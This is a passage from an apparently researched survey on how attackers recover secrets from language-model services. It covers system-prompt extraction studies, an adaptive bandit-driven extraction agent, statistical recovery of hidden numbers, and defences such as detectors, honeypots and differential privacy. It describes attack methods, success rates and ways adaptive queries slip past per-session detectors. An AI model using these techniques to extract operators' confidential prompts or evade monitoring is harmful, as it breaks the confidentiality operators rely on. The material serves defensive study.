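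But the attacker can make such a list only for very simple models. The lender's cutoff has 1,000 possible positions, whereas 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each have 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. The attacker may not even know the type of model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the attacker does, but when Tramèr and colleagues examined commercial services in 2016, Google did not say which training algorithm it used. An attacker who trains an imitation doesn't need the list, but gets a single model instead of a probability for each possible target.

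If the secret is only part of a language model, such as its last layer, the list is shorter. But the other layers also influence every answer, so the answers are no longer independent given the secret, as in membership inference.

The cutoff has 999 useful queries, which is a manageable number. Liu and colleagues' list of 100,000 prompts is also short enough to store, but there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 prompts from it. To compare even two of these choices exactly, the attacker would need to know, before paying for either set of answers, how well a student trained on each would perform.

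Defenders do react, as OpenAI and Google did when they changed their interfaces. Adaptive queries may also be easier to notice. In the October 2026 benchmark, two of the three detectors flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries, but no detector flagged more than one of the 20 SeqKD batches, whose queries came mostly from real users' prompts. The backward induction formula would not reflect this disadvantage of QEDKS, because it includes no penalty for queries that look suspicious.

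## Recovering system prompts and other secrets in the context

Membership inference and model extraction target what training left in a model's parameters. A system prompt is instead part of the *context*, the text a language model reads before it writes each answer. The model can therefore repeat the prompt word for word, and one answer may disclose the whole secret. The questioner's main difficulty is then finding a request that the model will not refuse.

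A context can also contain much simpler secrets, such as a PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a questioner can list them all and update their probabilities after each answer. Even if the model never states the PIN, its answers to unrelated requests may depend slightly on it. Recovering such a secret is much closer to the problem that backward induction solves.

### A fixed list of queries

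By 2023, users had posted what they believed were the system prompts of several commercial chatbots, but they rarely had the true text for comparison. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) set up services whose prompts they knew, using prompts from three collections and 11 language models. Each service received the same 105 queries, except that GPT-4 received only the 15 that had worked best in development. Every query started a new conversation.

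They counted an attacker's guess as an exact match if it contained every sentence of the true prompt, and as an approximate match if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. The table shows the average share of prompts recovered from five of the models.

| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
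| Vicuna-33B (version 1.3) | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |

A real attacker cannot check an extracted prompt against the true one, and a language model can easily invent a plausible prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to estimate how much of the true prompt each extracted text contained, given the texts that the other queries had produced. If several queries produce the same text, that text is less likely to be invented. They then checked the estimates against the true prompts. In their main results, more than 90% of the extracted texts that the second model rated as very likely correct were correct, except on Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%.

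Zhang and colleagues chose all of the attack's queries in advance. They expected that basing each query on earlier answers would work even better, but they did not test this. On GPT-4, 15 fixed queries already recovered most of the prompts, so adapting the queries could have improved the result only a little.

### When one answer contains the whole secret

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, used a stricter test. They put a random code of 16 letters and digits in the system prompt, told each model to protect it, and counted a success only if the exact code appeared in an answer. An AI agent steered by a human researcher tried to obtain the code from 363 models, and 296 disclosed it. Another 50 still needed further attempts when the count ended, and the researchers discarded the remaining 17.

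The code holds about 95 bits, so finding it with yes/no questions would take at least 96 of them. A single disclosure provides all 95 bits at once. Suppose a request has probability θ of making the model state the secret, and a refusal reveals nothing about what the secret is. The expected information gain is then

θ × H

where H is the entropy of the secret. A request that works one time in ten gains 9.5 bits on average, although it usually gains nothing.

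H is the same for every request, so a questioner who knew the success rates would send the request with the highest rate. If earlier refusals did not change those rates, looking ahead would not help. As in Boreale and Pampaloni's hardness proof, the only hard part is finding a query that works.

In practice, the attacker doesn't know the success rates. A refusal gives no information about the code, but it is evidence about which requests this model tends to refuse, and an adaptive attacker can use that evidence to choose its next request.

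### Twenty-eight strategies and 41 commercial models

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that learns in this way. They wrote 28 general strategies by hand, 14 for single requests and 14 for longer conversations. The agent chooses a strategy, writes the request and uses the result to decide what to try next.

Zheng and colleagues count at least 14 × 14¹⁰, or about 4 × 10¹², possible sequences for a ten-turn conversation. The full planning problem is larger because this figure counts only kinds of request. The agent can word each kind of request in many ways, and a full strategy tree would also need a branch for every answer the model might give.

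The agent uses a *bandit rule* instead of searching a tree. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payout rates are unknown. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far could miss a better one that was unlucky at first. The rule scores each machine by its average payout plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the gambler plays that machine more. A machine that has paid out once in two plays may therefore get the next turn ahead of one that has paid out six times in ten.

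The rule tracks what has worked, not what the system prompt might contain, and it doesn't plan ahead. In principle, backward induction could also find the best way to play the slot machines, treating the payout rates as the secret. But with 28 machines and 20 plays, it would have to work through about 10¹⁸ different records of wins and losses.

The agent had 20 attempts per model, so it could not try all 28 strategies on any of them, but it seldom needed to. By the study's own criterion, all 41 models revealed their system prompts, 33 of them in response to a single request. The first attempt succeeded for about 85% of the models, before the rule had any results from that model to use. Extraction took an average of 4.8 conversational turns for the 12 models with private parameters, 2.4 for the 23 with public parameters, and 1.3 for six community-modified models.

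#### Agreement is not the same as accuracy

The 100% success rate is based on how similar the extracted texts were to each other, because Zheng and colleagues did not have the true prompts of most of these models. They converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated two similarity scores. One score compared repeated attempts with the same strategy, and the other compared attempts with different strategies. An extraction counted as successful if the average of the two scores was at least 0.7.

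This criterion can't distinguish a true prompt from a description that a model gives consistently for some other reason. A model trained to be helpful and harmless may describe itself in those terms whatever its system prompt contains, or even without one. The researchers classified only 2% of the extractions as verbatim and 29% as detailed reconstructions. The other 68% contained little beyond the model's basic identity and generic guidelines.

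Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer in these texts, most often OpenAI, and six of them never named the right one in repeated attempts. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on other models' outputs. If they are right, a model can reliably repeat a false statement, and what it says about its instructions may come from its training data. The bandit rule makes the problem worse because it rewards agreement, so it favours strategies that produce repeatable text whether or not the text is true.

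The evidence is better for a few products. The extracted system prompt for xAI's model Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI has published. The extracted prompt for one component of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had a similarity of 0.94 to text recovered from the software itself. The project's website, *System Prompt Open* (2026), later reported a match of 85–95% between the Claude Code extractions and leaked source code. In conversations where the researchers knew the true prompt, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

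Given these checks, agreement is probably a useful sign of accuracy when a product has a long, specific prompt. The checks provide much less support for the 68% of extractions that were generic. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, for models with no public prompt, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Even agreement on specific details can be hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet, their extractions agreed with one another, but all lacked the same three sentences of a published version of the prompt and included one extra sentence. They thought Anthropic had most likely updated the prompt in the meantime.

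Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding standard than a similarity score alone in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, which tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. Where they could, they asked the developer whether the extracted text was genuine. Otherwise, they required the same content to appear in at least seven of ten repetitions of a query, and two researchers had to confirm the leak independently. Repeating a query cannot rule out a model inventing the same text each time. They found leaks in 1,064 applications, or 89%, with rates from 81% to 93.5% on individual platforms.

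*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts verbatim, near-verbatim and semantically equivalent reconstructions of the system prompt as leakage. A paraphrase would be enough for a competitor who wants to imitate a product, but someone looking for a password in the prompt would need its exact text.

#### What the bandit rule added

Zheng and colleagues also ran tests with known prompts, which show the benefit of adapting more clearly. The next table shows the highest similarity to the true prompt that each method reached on Claude Sonnet 4.

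| How the agent chose its requests | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request every time | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Strategies chosen by the bandit rule | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

With three attempts, the plain request did best. With five, the bandit rule reached a similarity that random choice needed ten attempts to match. By ten attempts, the bandit rule's advantage over random choice had fallen to 0.022. The figures also overstate the performance of any method that produces varied results, because they are based on its best attempt, and an attacker without the true prompt would not know which attempt that was.

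The adaptive agent also had mixed results against a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests from earlier research. With three attempts on each of four models, the catalogue did better on average, with a similarity of 0.84 compared with the agent's 0.76. The catalogue was clearly better on two models, the methods tied on a third, and the agent was slightly better on GPT-4o, the most resistant model. Zheng and colleagues emphasize that their agent's results varied less between models, which is an advantage for an attacker who doesn't know how resistant the target is.

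The agent and the catalogue were compared with 15 attempts each on two coding assistants whose prompts are available in their source code. The catalogue scored higher on Google's Gemini CLI (0.919 to the agent's 0.872), and the agent scored higher on OpenAI's Codex CLI (0.671 to 0.589).

### A short number that the model never states

In experiments on inadvertent leakage, Fairoze and colleagues put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in the system prompt of each of eight models, with an instruction never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests in a preliminary test. The attacker could not expect a single answer to reveal the number, so it sent ordinary requests unrelated to the secret and looked for statistical traces of the number in the answers.

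To interpret those traces, the attacker needs to know how likely each answer would be under each possible number. Fairoze and colleagues estimated this before the attack began:

1. They wrote their own system prompts containing numbers they had chosen, and sent the same ordinary requests to the same public model.
2. They used the answers, each labelled with the number that had been in the context, to train a smaller language model (the *decoder*) to estimate the probability of each digit from an answer.
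3. They tested the decoder on answers from contexts that they had left out of its training. For one- and two-digit secrets, the same numbers also appeared in the training data, but at four digits only 5 of 98 did, and at eight digits none did.

The first step has the same purpose as training shadow models for membership inference, but it takes much less compute because the attacker changes only the text that the model reads and doesn't need to train a copy of the target.

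In the general form of the attack, the attacker calculates a likelihood for every possible secret x by multiplying the probabilities of the answers received:

L(x) = p(y₁ | x, a₁) · p(y₂ | x, a₂) · …

Here a₁ and a₂ are the queries, and y₁ and y₂ are the answers. The attacker guesses the secret with the highest likelihood. If all the secrets were equally likely at first, this is also the most probable secret by Bayes' rule.

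#### How avoiding a number can reveal it

A likely reason for the leakage is that the models avoid writing the secret number. Suppose a model that produces random two-digit numbers always avoids the secret one and picks evenly among the others. The attacker can then rule out every number it writes. An answer containing 20 different numbers would reduce the candidates from 100 to 80, giving the attacker 0.32 bits of information about the secret.

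Real models are less regular, but Fairoze and colleagues found the same general pattern. Models that avoided the secret more strongly tended to leak it more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leaked a lot and models that hardly leaked. When the context contained other numbers of the same length, the protected number was the only one the decoder recovered more often than chance.

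The results varied greatly with the model and the length of the number. On eight-digit numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never exceeded chance on numbers of four or more digits.

#### Mixed evidence on adapting

Fairoze and colleagues tried to recover four-digit numbers using either fixed requests or an adaptive method that infers one digit at a time and uses the digits it has found in its next request. The table shows how often each method recovered the whole number.

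| Model | Fixed requests | Adaptive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 23% |

Adapting nearly doubled the success rate on one model and nearly halved it on the other. One possible reason is that the adaptive method commits to the most probable digit at each step and never revises it, so after a wrong digit, all later requests start from a false assumption. To recover all four digits 82% of the time, each step must be right about 95% of the time on average. At 69% per step, the overall rate falls to 23%.

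The two methods also differ in more than how they choose requests. The adaptive method used a larger decoder and trained it on 50,000 secrets with one answer each per digit position, while the fixed method used 1,000 secrets with ten answers each. Collecting the training data took 200,000 queries for the adaptive method and 10,000 for the fixed method, which raised the estimated cost for Claude Opus 4.6 from about $250 to about $5,000. The improvement on Claude therefore cannot be attributed to adaptation alone, and the extra data makes the poor result on Gemini more surprising.

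The adaptive method is also greedy. It selects each request to settle the next digit, regardless of how that request might help with later ones, so the experiment provides no evidence about the value of looking ahead.

#### Whether a memory was in the context

Some assistants store facts about their users and add them to the context. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether someone could tell from an assistant's output if a particular stored fact had been in the context, which is a yes/no secret, as in membership inference. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 facts from a single user profile.

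The trained decoder detected 64% of the facts present, with a false-positive rate of 32%. A language model that looked only for facts stated in the text detected 8%, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. At the same 2.4% rate, the trained decoder detected 14%. It found traces that the other method missed, but most of its extra detections came only with a much higher false-positive rate.

### A "dynamic programming" formula that looks one step ahead

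One paper does describe the best attacker in the language of planning. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, consider an assistant with access to a company's private documents. They treat the secret as a random variable and say that they formalize the optimal strategy "in a dynamic programming sense". In the notation used for backward induction above, their formula chooses the query that achieves

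maxₐ Iₐ(p)

where p is the belief after all the answers so far and Iₐ(p) is the expected gain from the next answer. The recursion for the best strategy has a second term:

maxₐ [ Iₐ(p) + Σ pₐ(y) · Vₗ₋₁(pᵃʸ) ]

The second term is the value of the remaining queries. Without it, the formula describes a greedy questioner, who takes earlier answers into account through p but does not plan beyond the next answer.

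Elsewhere in the paper, Balashov and colleagues say the attacker aims to maximize the total information in a conversation's answers. Backward induction is designed for that aim, but they don't give a recursion that would achieve it. The two formulas can lead to different choices, as in the exclusive-or problem, where a greedy questioner gains 0.06 bits from two queries and a planner gains 1 bit.

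The greedy strategy is already optimal when truthful yes/no questions can always split the remaining candidates in half. It is also optimal in the simple disclosure problem above, where each request reveals either everything or nothing and the success rates are known.

### The planning assumptions for open text and short numbers

The attack assumes a known list of possible secrets, which system prompts and free-text secrets in general do not have. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to extract them because their framework breaks a secret into a finite number of yes/no questions. A short number fits much better, but the attacker must know how many digits it has. The experiment used random digits, whereas people often choose PINs that represent dates, so a realistic prior would be uneven.

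Some narrower questions about system prompts have only a few possible answers. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studies how to tell whether two chatbots run exactly the same system prompt, which is a yes/no question even when the prompt is unknown. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify which of six language models was behind a service. They gave each candidate the recovered prompt and chose the one whose answers most resembled the service's. This was right for 72% of 60 services, compared with 17% for guessing.

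The attacker can estimate answer probabilities for a short number by experimenting with the public model, but the estimates may not fit the real deployment. Using two-digit numbers, Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder with one wording of the confidentiality instruction and tested it with others. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it identified between 66% and 71% of digits whatever the wording. On Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy was 43% with the original instruction, 64% with a long and strict policy, and 5% with a brief request for privacy, below the 10% expected from guessing. Stricter instructions made the number easier to recover from Claude, perhaps because the model avoided it more consistently.

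To recover a system prompt, the attacker mainly needs to know how likely each request is to succeed. That depends on the model and on its secret instructions, which the attacker doesn't yet know. The bandit rule estimates these probabilities during the attack, while backward induction requires them before the first query.

Zhang and colleagues started a new conversation for every query, which came close to satisfying the assumption that answers are independent once the secret is fixed. The assumption holds if the secret is the entire context and the model doesn't change. If the secret is only a number within a longer prompt, the rest of the prompt influences every answer, so multiplying the likelihoods could make an attacker too confident, as in membership inference. The experiments on short numbers largely avoided this problem because the attacker's own prompts had the same surrounding text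 as the target's.

Longer conversations break the assumption in a different way, because the model reads the earlier exchanges before it answers. Eight of the 41 commercial models revealed their prompts only over several turns. In *Prompt Leakage effect and mitigation strategies for multi-turn LLM Applications*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues designed a multi-turn attack that raised the average success rate across ten models above its initial 17.7%. A planner could still handle such conversations by including their full text in the state, but different conversations would then rarely lead to the same state, so the planner would lose much of the saving from using beliefs.

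The inadvertent-leakage study used 18 types of ordinary request for its fixed attacks, which is few enough to list. The answers are the bigger obstacle, since each is free text and the tree needs a branch for every possible one. The decoder makes an answer manageable after it arrives, but planning requires predicting which answers each request might produce. For system prompts, the list of 28 strategies is short only because the agent chooses the wording later.

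The experiments with short numbers kept the secret and the model's instructions fixed while the attacker asked questions, so they did not test a defender who reacts. Operators of real services can revise a system prompt at any time, as may have happened with Claude 3, and can use detectors to look for extraction attempts. An attacker who uses several queries to learn which requests work may give the operator time to respond.

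## Defences that change the planning problem

An operator can protect an AI model's secrets by changing parts of the planning problem. A query limit shortens the horizon. Rounding answers, adding noise or withholding probabilities changes the answer tables. Keeping a secret out of the model and its context removes it from the problem. Detecting suspicious queries and reacting to them changes the system's behaviour in ways that the planner's tables do not include.

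### Query limits and multiple accounts

The value of a query limit depends on how much one answer can reveal. An operator who knows the most an answer can reveal can use Fano's inequality to set the limit below the number of queries any strategy would need. But most of the 41 commercial models in the *Just Ask* study revealed what appeared to be their system prompt after a single request, and one query is often enough for membership inference. Limits are more useful against model copying, which usually takes many more queries.

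Operators normally count queries by account, and one attacker may have many accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries each, 50 accounts can make 50,000. The accounts that Anthropic said were used to copy Claude averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit low enough to stop them would probably have affected many ordinary customers too. A single limit on everyone's combined queries would prevent attackers from getting more queries by adding accounts, but a busy service would soon reach it.

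### Altering only the most revealing answers

Noise usually makes every answer a little worse, even though only some answers reveal much. For example, only applicants near the lender's secret cutoff help an attacker locate it.

*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to services that recommend decisions. A video app, for example, might predict which types of video a user will click on, solve an optimization problem, and return only the best selection. Many different predictions lead to the same selection. Near a *decision boundary*, however, a tiny change in the predictions changes the selection, so these answers reveal the most about the hidden prediction model.

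Their defence checks whether a small change in the predictions would make a different decision best. If not, the service returns the true best decision. If so, it picks at random from the best decision and its close alternatives, and returns the same pick whenever that set of candidates comes up again. An attacker therefore can't remove the noise by repeating a query, which would work on the hospital's noisy ages. Reusing picks also violates the planning assumption that answers are independent once the secret is fixed.

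Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the average loss in decision quality, judged by the service's own predictions, is at most proportional to the size of change the check allows for. In simulations, three attacks recovered the undefended model almost exactly within 3,000 queries. With the defence, the attacks' errors kept falling with more queries, but after 3,000 queries they were still higher than without the defence.

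A second test used data from a short-video service. When the defence altered few decisions, an adaptive attack that concentrated on the boundaries was more accurate than a non-adaptive one. As the defence altered more decisions, the adaptive attack's error rose faster than the non-adaptive attack's, because the defence altered the answers to the most informative queries. The proof that attackers must make a certain minimum error covers only attackers who assume the returned decisions are unaltered. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave for future work the case where attackers account for the defence.

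### Differential privacy as a limit on every strategy

Differential privacy limits what answers can reveal about any one record, whatever strategy the questioner uses. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define it for a randomized procedure M that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

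for every two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs. Here ε measures privacy loss and no longer stands for the probability of error. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases where the loss is greater.

When δ is 0, an answer can multiply or divide the odds that a record is in the data by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.105, so one answer can raise an attacker's belief from 50% to at most 52.5%. The source can achieve this for a simple count, such as the number of patients with flu, by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10. Noise of that size hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 12 almost useless.

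#### Adding up many answers

Each further answer can change the odds by at most another factor of e^ε, so k answers can change them by a factor of at most e^(kε). This rule, that privacy losses add up, is called *basic composition*. It holds for every adaptive strategy because no permitted question, however the questioner chooses it, has an answer that exceeds the per-answer limit. Proving the rule therefore doesn't require searching the tree of beliefs.

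For 100 answers with ε = 0.1, the basic total is 10. That allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee at all. But the odds grow that much only if every answer points the same way as strongly as possible. In practice, some noisy answers suggest that the record is present and others that it is absent, so they partly cancel. *Advanced composition* takes this into account in return for a small probability of failure, the slack δ̂. When each answer has δ = 0, the total is

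ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k · ln(1/δ̂))

With 100 answers and a slack of 10⁻⁵, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 4.80, for a total of about 5.9. The advanced rule helps only when there are enough answers for the cancelling to matter:

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Basic total | Advanced total, slack 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

Even a total of 5.9 allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 350, but few attackers would reach this worst case. Rogers and colleagues cite a theorem by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath that can be used to calculate the average case. It implies that an answer with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 reveals no more about a record's presence than a yes/no answer that is right 52.5% of the time. A majority vote over 100 such answers is right about 69% of the time. If the record is equally likely to be present or absent, no adaptive strategy with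 100 answers can do better.

#### Paying the cost during training

A service that adds noise to each answer uses up some of its privacy budget every time, and users with separate accounts all draw on the same budget. Developers can avoid this by making the training procedure differentially private. The guarantee then covers the finished model and anything computed from it, so users can send any number of queries, from any number of accounts, without adding to the privacy loss for the training data. However, noise during training generally makes the model less accurate.

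#### Budgets that adapt to the answers

The composition rules above let an analyst choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but the analyst must decide in advance how many questions to ask and how much privacy loss to allow for each. This is awkward if the analyst discovers halfway through that one precise answer would be more useful than ten vague ones.

Rogers and colleagues introduced *privacy filters* to remove this restriction. A filter keeps a running total of privacy loss and cuts off access before the total exceeds the budget. Adding up the losses as they arise is valid under the basic rule, but putting them into the advanced formula is not always valid. Rogers and colleagues proposed a valid alternative with larger constants, which allowed fewer queries.

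Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed almost all of this penalty. Their filter requires

√(2 · ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½ · Σε²

to stay within the budget, where Σε² is the sum of the squared costs. This gives 5.3 for the 100 answers above, slightly less than the older formula. It gives the same total for 60 answers at ε = 0.1 followed by 10 at ε = 0.2, because an answer with twice the ε uses four times as much of the sum. The analyst can decide on this change after seeing the first 60 answers.

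Backward induction is also useful for checking filters. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, describe a game between an analyst, who tries to cause as much privacy loss as possible, and a curator, who follows a fixed rule about which queries to accept. For each acceptable query, they combine its privacy loss with the worst loss that could follow under the rule, then take the worst result over all acceptable queries. This is a Bellman equation like the one for the best questioning strategy, but the defender can use it to calculate the most privacy loss a rule could allow.

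Their analysis finds that an adaptive analyst can sometimes exceed the intended limit when a filter tracks privacy loss more exactly. Simpler accounting describes each query's privacy loss with a single number, ε, and letting the analyst choose these losses adaptively adds nothing to the total. The more exact method tracks the whole distribution of each query's loss, which should allow more queries within the same budget, but the limit can fail if the filter simply compares the exact running total with the budget. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) finds the same problem with subsampled Gaussian noise, the main method for training models privately. For the most widely used version of the filter, Regehr and colleagues prove that the excess is at most a polylogarithmic factor, which grows only as a power of a logarithm.

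#### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy protects individual training records. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that it does not directly protect the deployed model, so an attacker can still copy the function of a model trained with differential privacy.

It doesn't protect a system prompt either, because the developer adds the prompt after training. Applying the same definition to prompts would require any two prompts to produce almost the same answers, but a system prompt is meant to change the answers.

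Even for training data, the basic guarantee covers only one record at a time. If the same fact appears in ten records, removing all ten can change the odds by a factor of up to e^(10ε). The strength of a differential privacy guarantee therefore depends on details such as the value of ε and what counts as a record. NIST has published guidelines for evaluating these guarantees, partly because a lack of standards makes it hard to judge what software vendors promise.

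### Removing the secret from the context

If a password is not in the model's context or training data, the model's answers have the same probabilities whatever the password is. Every query then gains 0 bits about the password, so planning doesn't help. A developer can often arrange this by having ordinary software check passwords and permissions. Instructions are harder to remove because the model needs them to do its job, but a developer can replace them with a version that is less useful to a reader.

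*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* compares several such defences with AdvGuard, a detector released in October 2026. The test used four small open models and two automated attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The next table shows how often the attacks recovered the exact prompt, and how much the recovered text overlapped with the prompt, measured by ROUGE-L from 0 to 1. Each range covers all eight combinations of model and attack.

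| Defence | Exact prompt recovered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.91–0.98 |
| Protective instructions around the user's input | 22–93% | 0.68–0.92 |
| Removing prompt text from answers | 0–19% | 0.34–0.66 |
| Obfuscated version of the prompt | 0–4% | 0.13–0.61 |
| Rewriting suspicious answers using a dummy prompt | 0–1% | 0.12–0.37 |
| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.12–0.52 |

Telling the model to protect its prompt was the least reliable defence. Rewriting suspicious answers with a dummy prompt, which takes the secret out of the context for those answers, did about as well as AdvGuard at preventing exact recovery. But it requires control over how the model generates text, whereas AdvGuard needs only the incoming queries. In some cases the recovered text still overlapped considerably with the real prompt, so an attacker may get a useful paraphrase even when exact recovery is rare.

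### Detecting a series of queries

AdvGuard is designed to detect attempts to extract a system prompt, including those in which no single query is suspicious. It scores each query separately, then checks for unusually strong similarities among the queries in a session. Its classifier is trained on examples of extraction sessions and of ordinary repetitive work, such as revising a document, to tell the two apart. If AdvGuard detects an attack, it blocks the user's later queries in that session.

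When one query in ten came from an attack, AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the others. When the other queries came from ordinary multi-turn conversations, it detected every attack query and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of the rest. It added about 33 milliseconds per query on average.

Attacks are probably much rarer than that in real use. If one query in 10,000 came from an attack, a million queries would contain 100 attack queries. At the false-positive rates measured on conversations, AdvGuard would also flag between 13,000 and 34,000 innocent queries, so nearly all the people it interrupted would be ordinary users.

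AdvGuard keeps a separate record for each session, and the study excludes cooperation between accounts. Linking sessions might help counter such cooperation, but the operator would have to keep and compare more information about its users. The researchers also emphasize that lower measured leakage does not prove that the prompt is confidential.

### A honeypot for adaptive attackers

An operator can also respond to a suspected attack without refusing to answer. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) tests a *honeypot*, a decoy designed to use up an attacker's queries. It targets attackers who copy a model by asking follow-up questions about things mentioned in the model's answers.

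The defence uses 1,500 decoy topics prepared for a subject area, such as obsolete medical theories. The information is true, but learning it does little to help a copy of the model answer modern medical questions. When a session looks like an extraction attempt, the service adds a brief mention of a decoy topic to its normal answer. A follow-up question about that topic leads to more decoys.

In the main experiment, the attacker used 500 queries to GPT-4.1 to train a copy based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often the copy agreed with GPT-4.1, averaged over five medical, financial and legal tests, and the reported downside for ordinary users.

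| Defence | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0% |
| Altered outputs | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| Watermark | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Query detection (PRADA) | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| An earlier honeypot (HoneypotNet) | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| New honeypot | 37.8% | 0% |

The new honeypot reduced agreement by 6.2 percentage points, more than any of the others. But altering outputs helped the copy on one financial test, where agreement rose from 28.4% to 33.7%.

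The honeypot's detector flagged none of 8,242 ordinary test questions. This result is a little optimistic, because Dai and Dong chose the threshold after trying several values on the same questions. They also checked simulated or observed heavy use by legitimate users. These users' suspicion scores came close to the threshold, but most did not cross it.

The honeypot's effect depended on how the attacker chose queries. On one medical test, it reduced agreement by 7.8 points when the attacker asked follow-up questions, and by 4.4 when the attacker picked uncertain inputs from an existing pool. It had almost no effect on a fixed list. The decoys exploit the attacker's measure of uncertainty. The copy knows little about obsolete medicine, so questions on that subject seem informative, but the answers are irrelevant to the attacker's goal. Adapting had another disadvantage in the October 2026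 extraction benchmark, where detectors flagged the adaptive attack far more often than a fixed list.

Multiple accounts also weaken this defence, because its detector accumulates evidence only within a session. When Dai and Dong split the same 500 queries across 20 sessions, the reduction in agreement fell from 8.2 points to 1.1 points, which is small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

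### When the defender is also a player

An attacker may still be able to plan against a defence that follows a fixed rule. An attacker who knew AdvGuard's exact rule could in principle treat it as part of the system and include the session's history in the state. The tree would grow, but backward induction would still apply. If the defender instead chooses a rule by anticipating the attacker, while the attacker tries to anticipate the defender, the problem becomes a game and backward induction no longer suffices.

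*Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The secret x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the attacker enters a number a, also 0 or 1. The defender secretly runs one of two programs. Program 0 reports whether x is at most a, and Program 1 reports whether x is at least a. The table shows the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly if they know which program ran.

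| | Attacker enters 0 | Attacker enters 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs Program 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Defender runs Program 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the defender always ran Program 0, the attacker could enter 0 and learn the secret every time, but if the attacker always entered 0, the defender could run Program 1 and reveal nothing. The only *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. The attacker then guesses correctly 3/4 of the time.

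Boreale and Pampaloni's attacker never needs to choose at random, because the system is fixed. A defender who can change the system can exploit a predictable attacker. Alvim and colleagues believe they were the first in quantitative information flow to prove that the best attack must sometimes be random.

The longer version of *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) explains a second advantage that randomness gives the defender. Suppose one oracle always tells the truth and another always lies. A questioner who knows which one is speaking can learn the answer to a yes/no question from either, but learns nothing if a hidden coin toss decides which one replies. In ordinary game theory, the value of a random choice is the average of its options' values, which would be 1 bit here, but the actual value is 0. The paper shows that equilibria still exist and gives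 methods for calculating them.

In the example with two programs, the defender is also the person who needs the result, and he knows which program ran. Customers of a public AI service would not have that knowledge. If the service secretly chose at random whether to tell the truth, its answers would be as useless to them as to an attacker.

*Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) extends these games to players who take turns. In the table above, the player who moves second, having seen the other's choice, can always get the result they want, which is learning the secret for the attacker and protecting it for the defender. The analysis assumes that both players know every available action and its payoff, which is a lot to expect of an attacker who knows the service only through its answers.

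Backward induction can handle some games of this kind. Suppose the defender sees each query before choosing an answering rule d, the choice of rule does not depend on the secret, and the attacker then learns which rule applied. The recursion becomes

Vₗ(p) = maxₐ min_d [ I(p; a, d) + Σ p(y | a, d) · Vₗ₋₁(p′) ]

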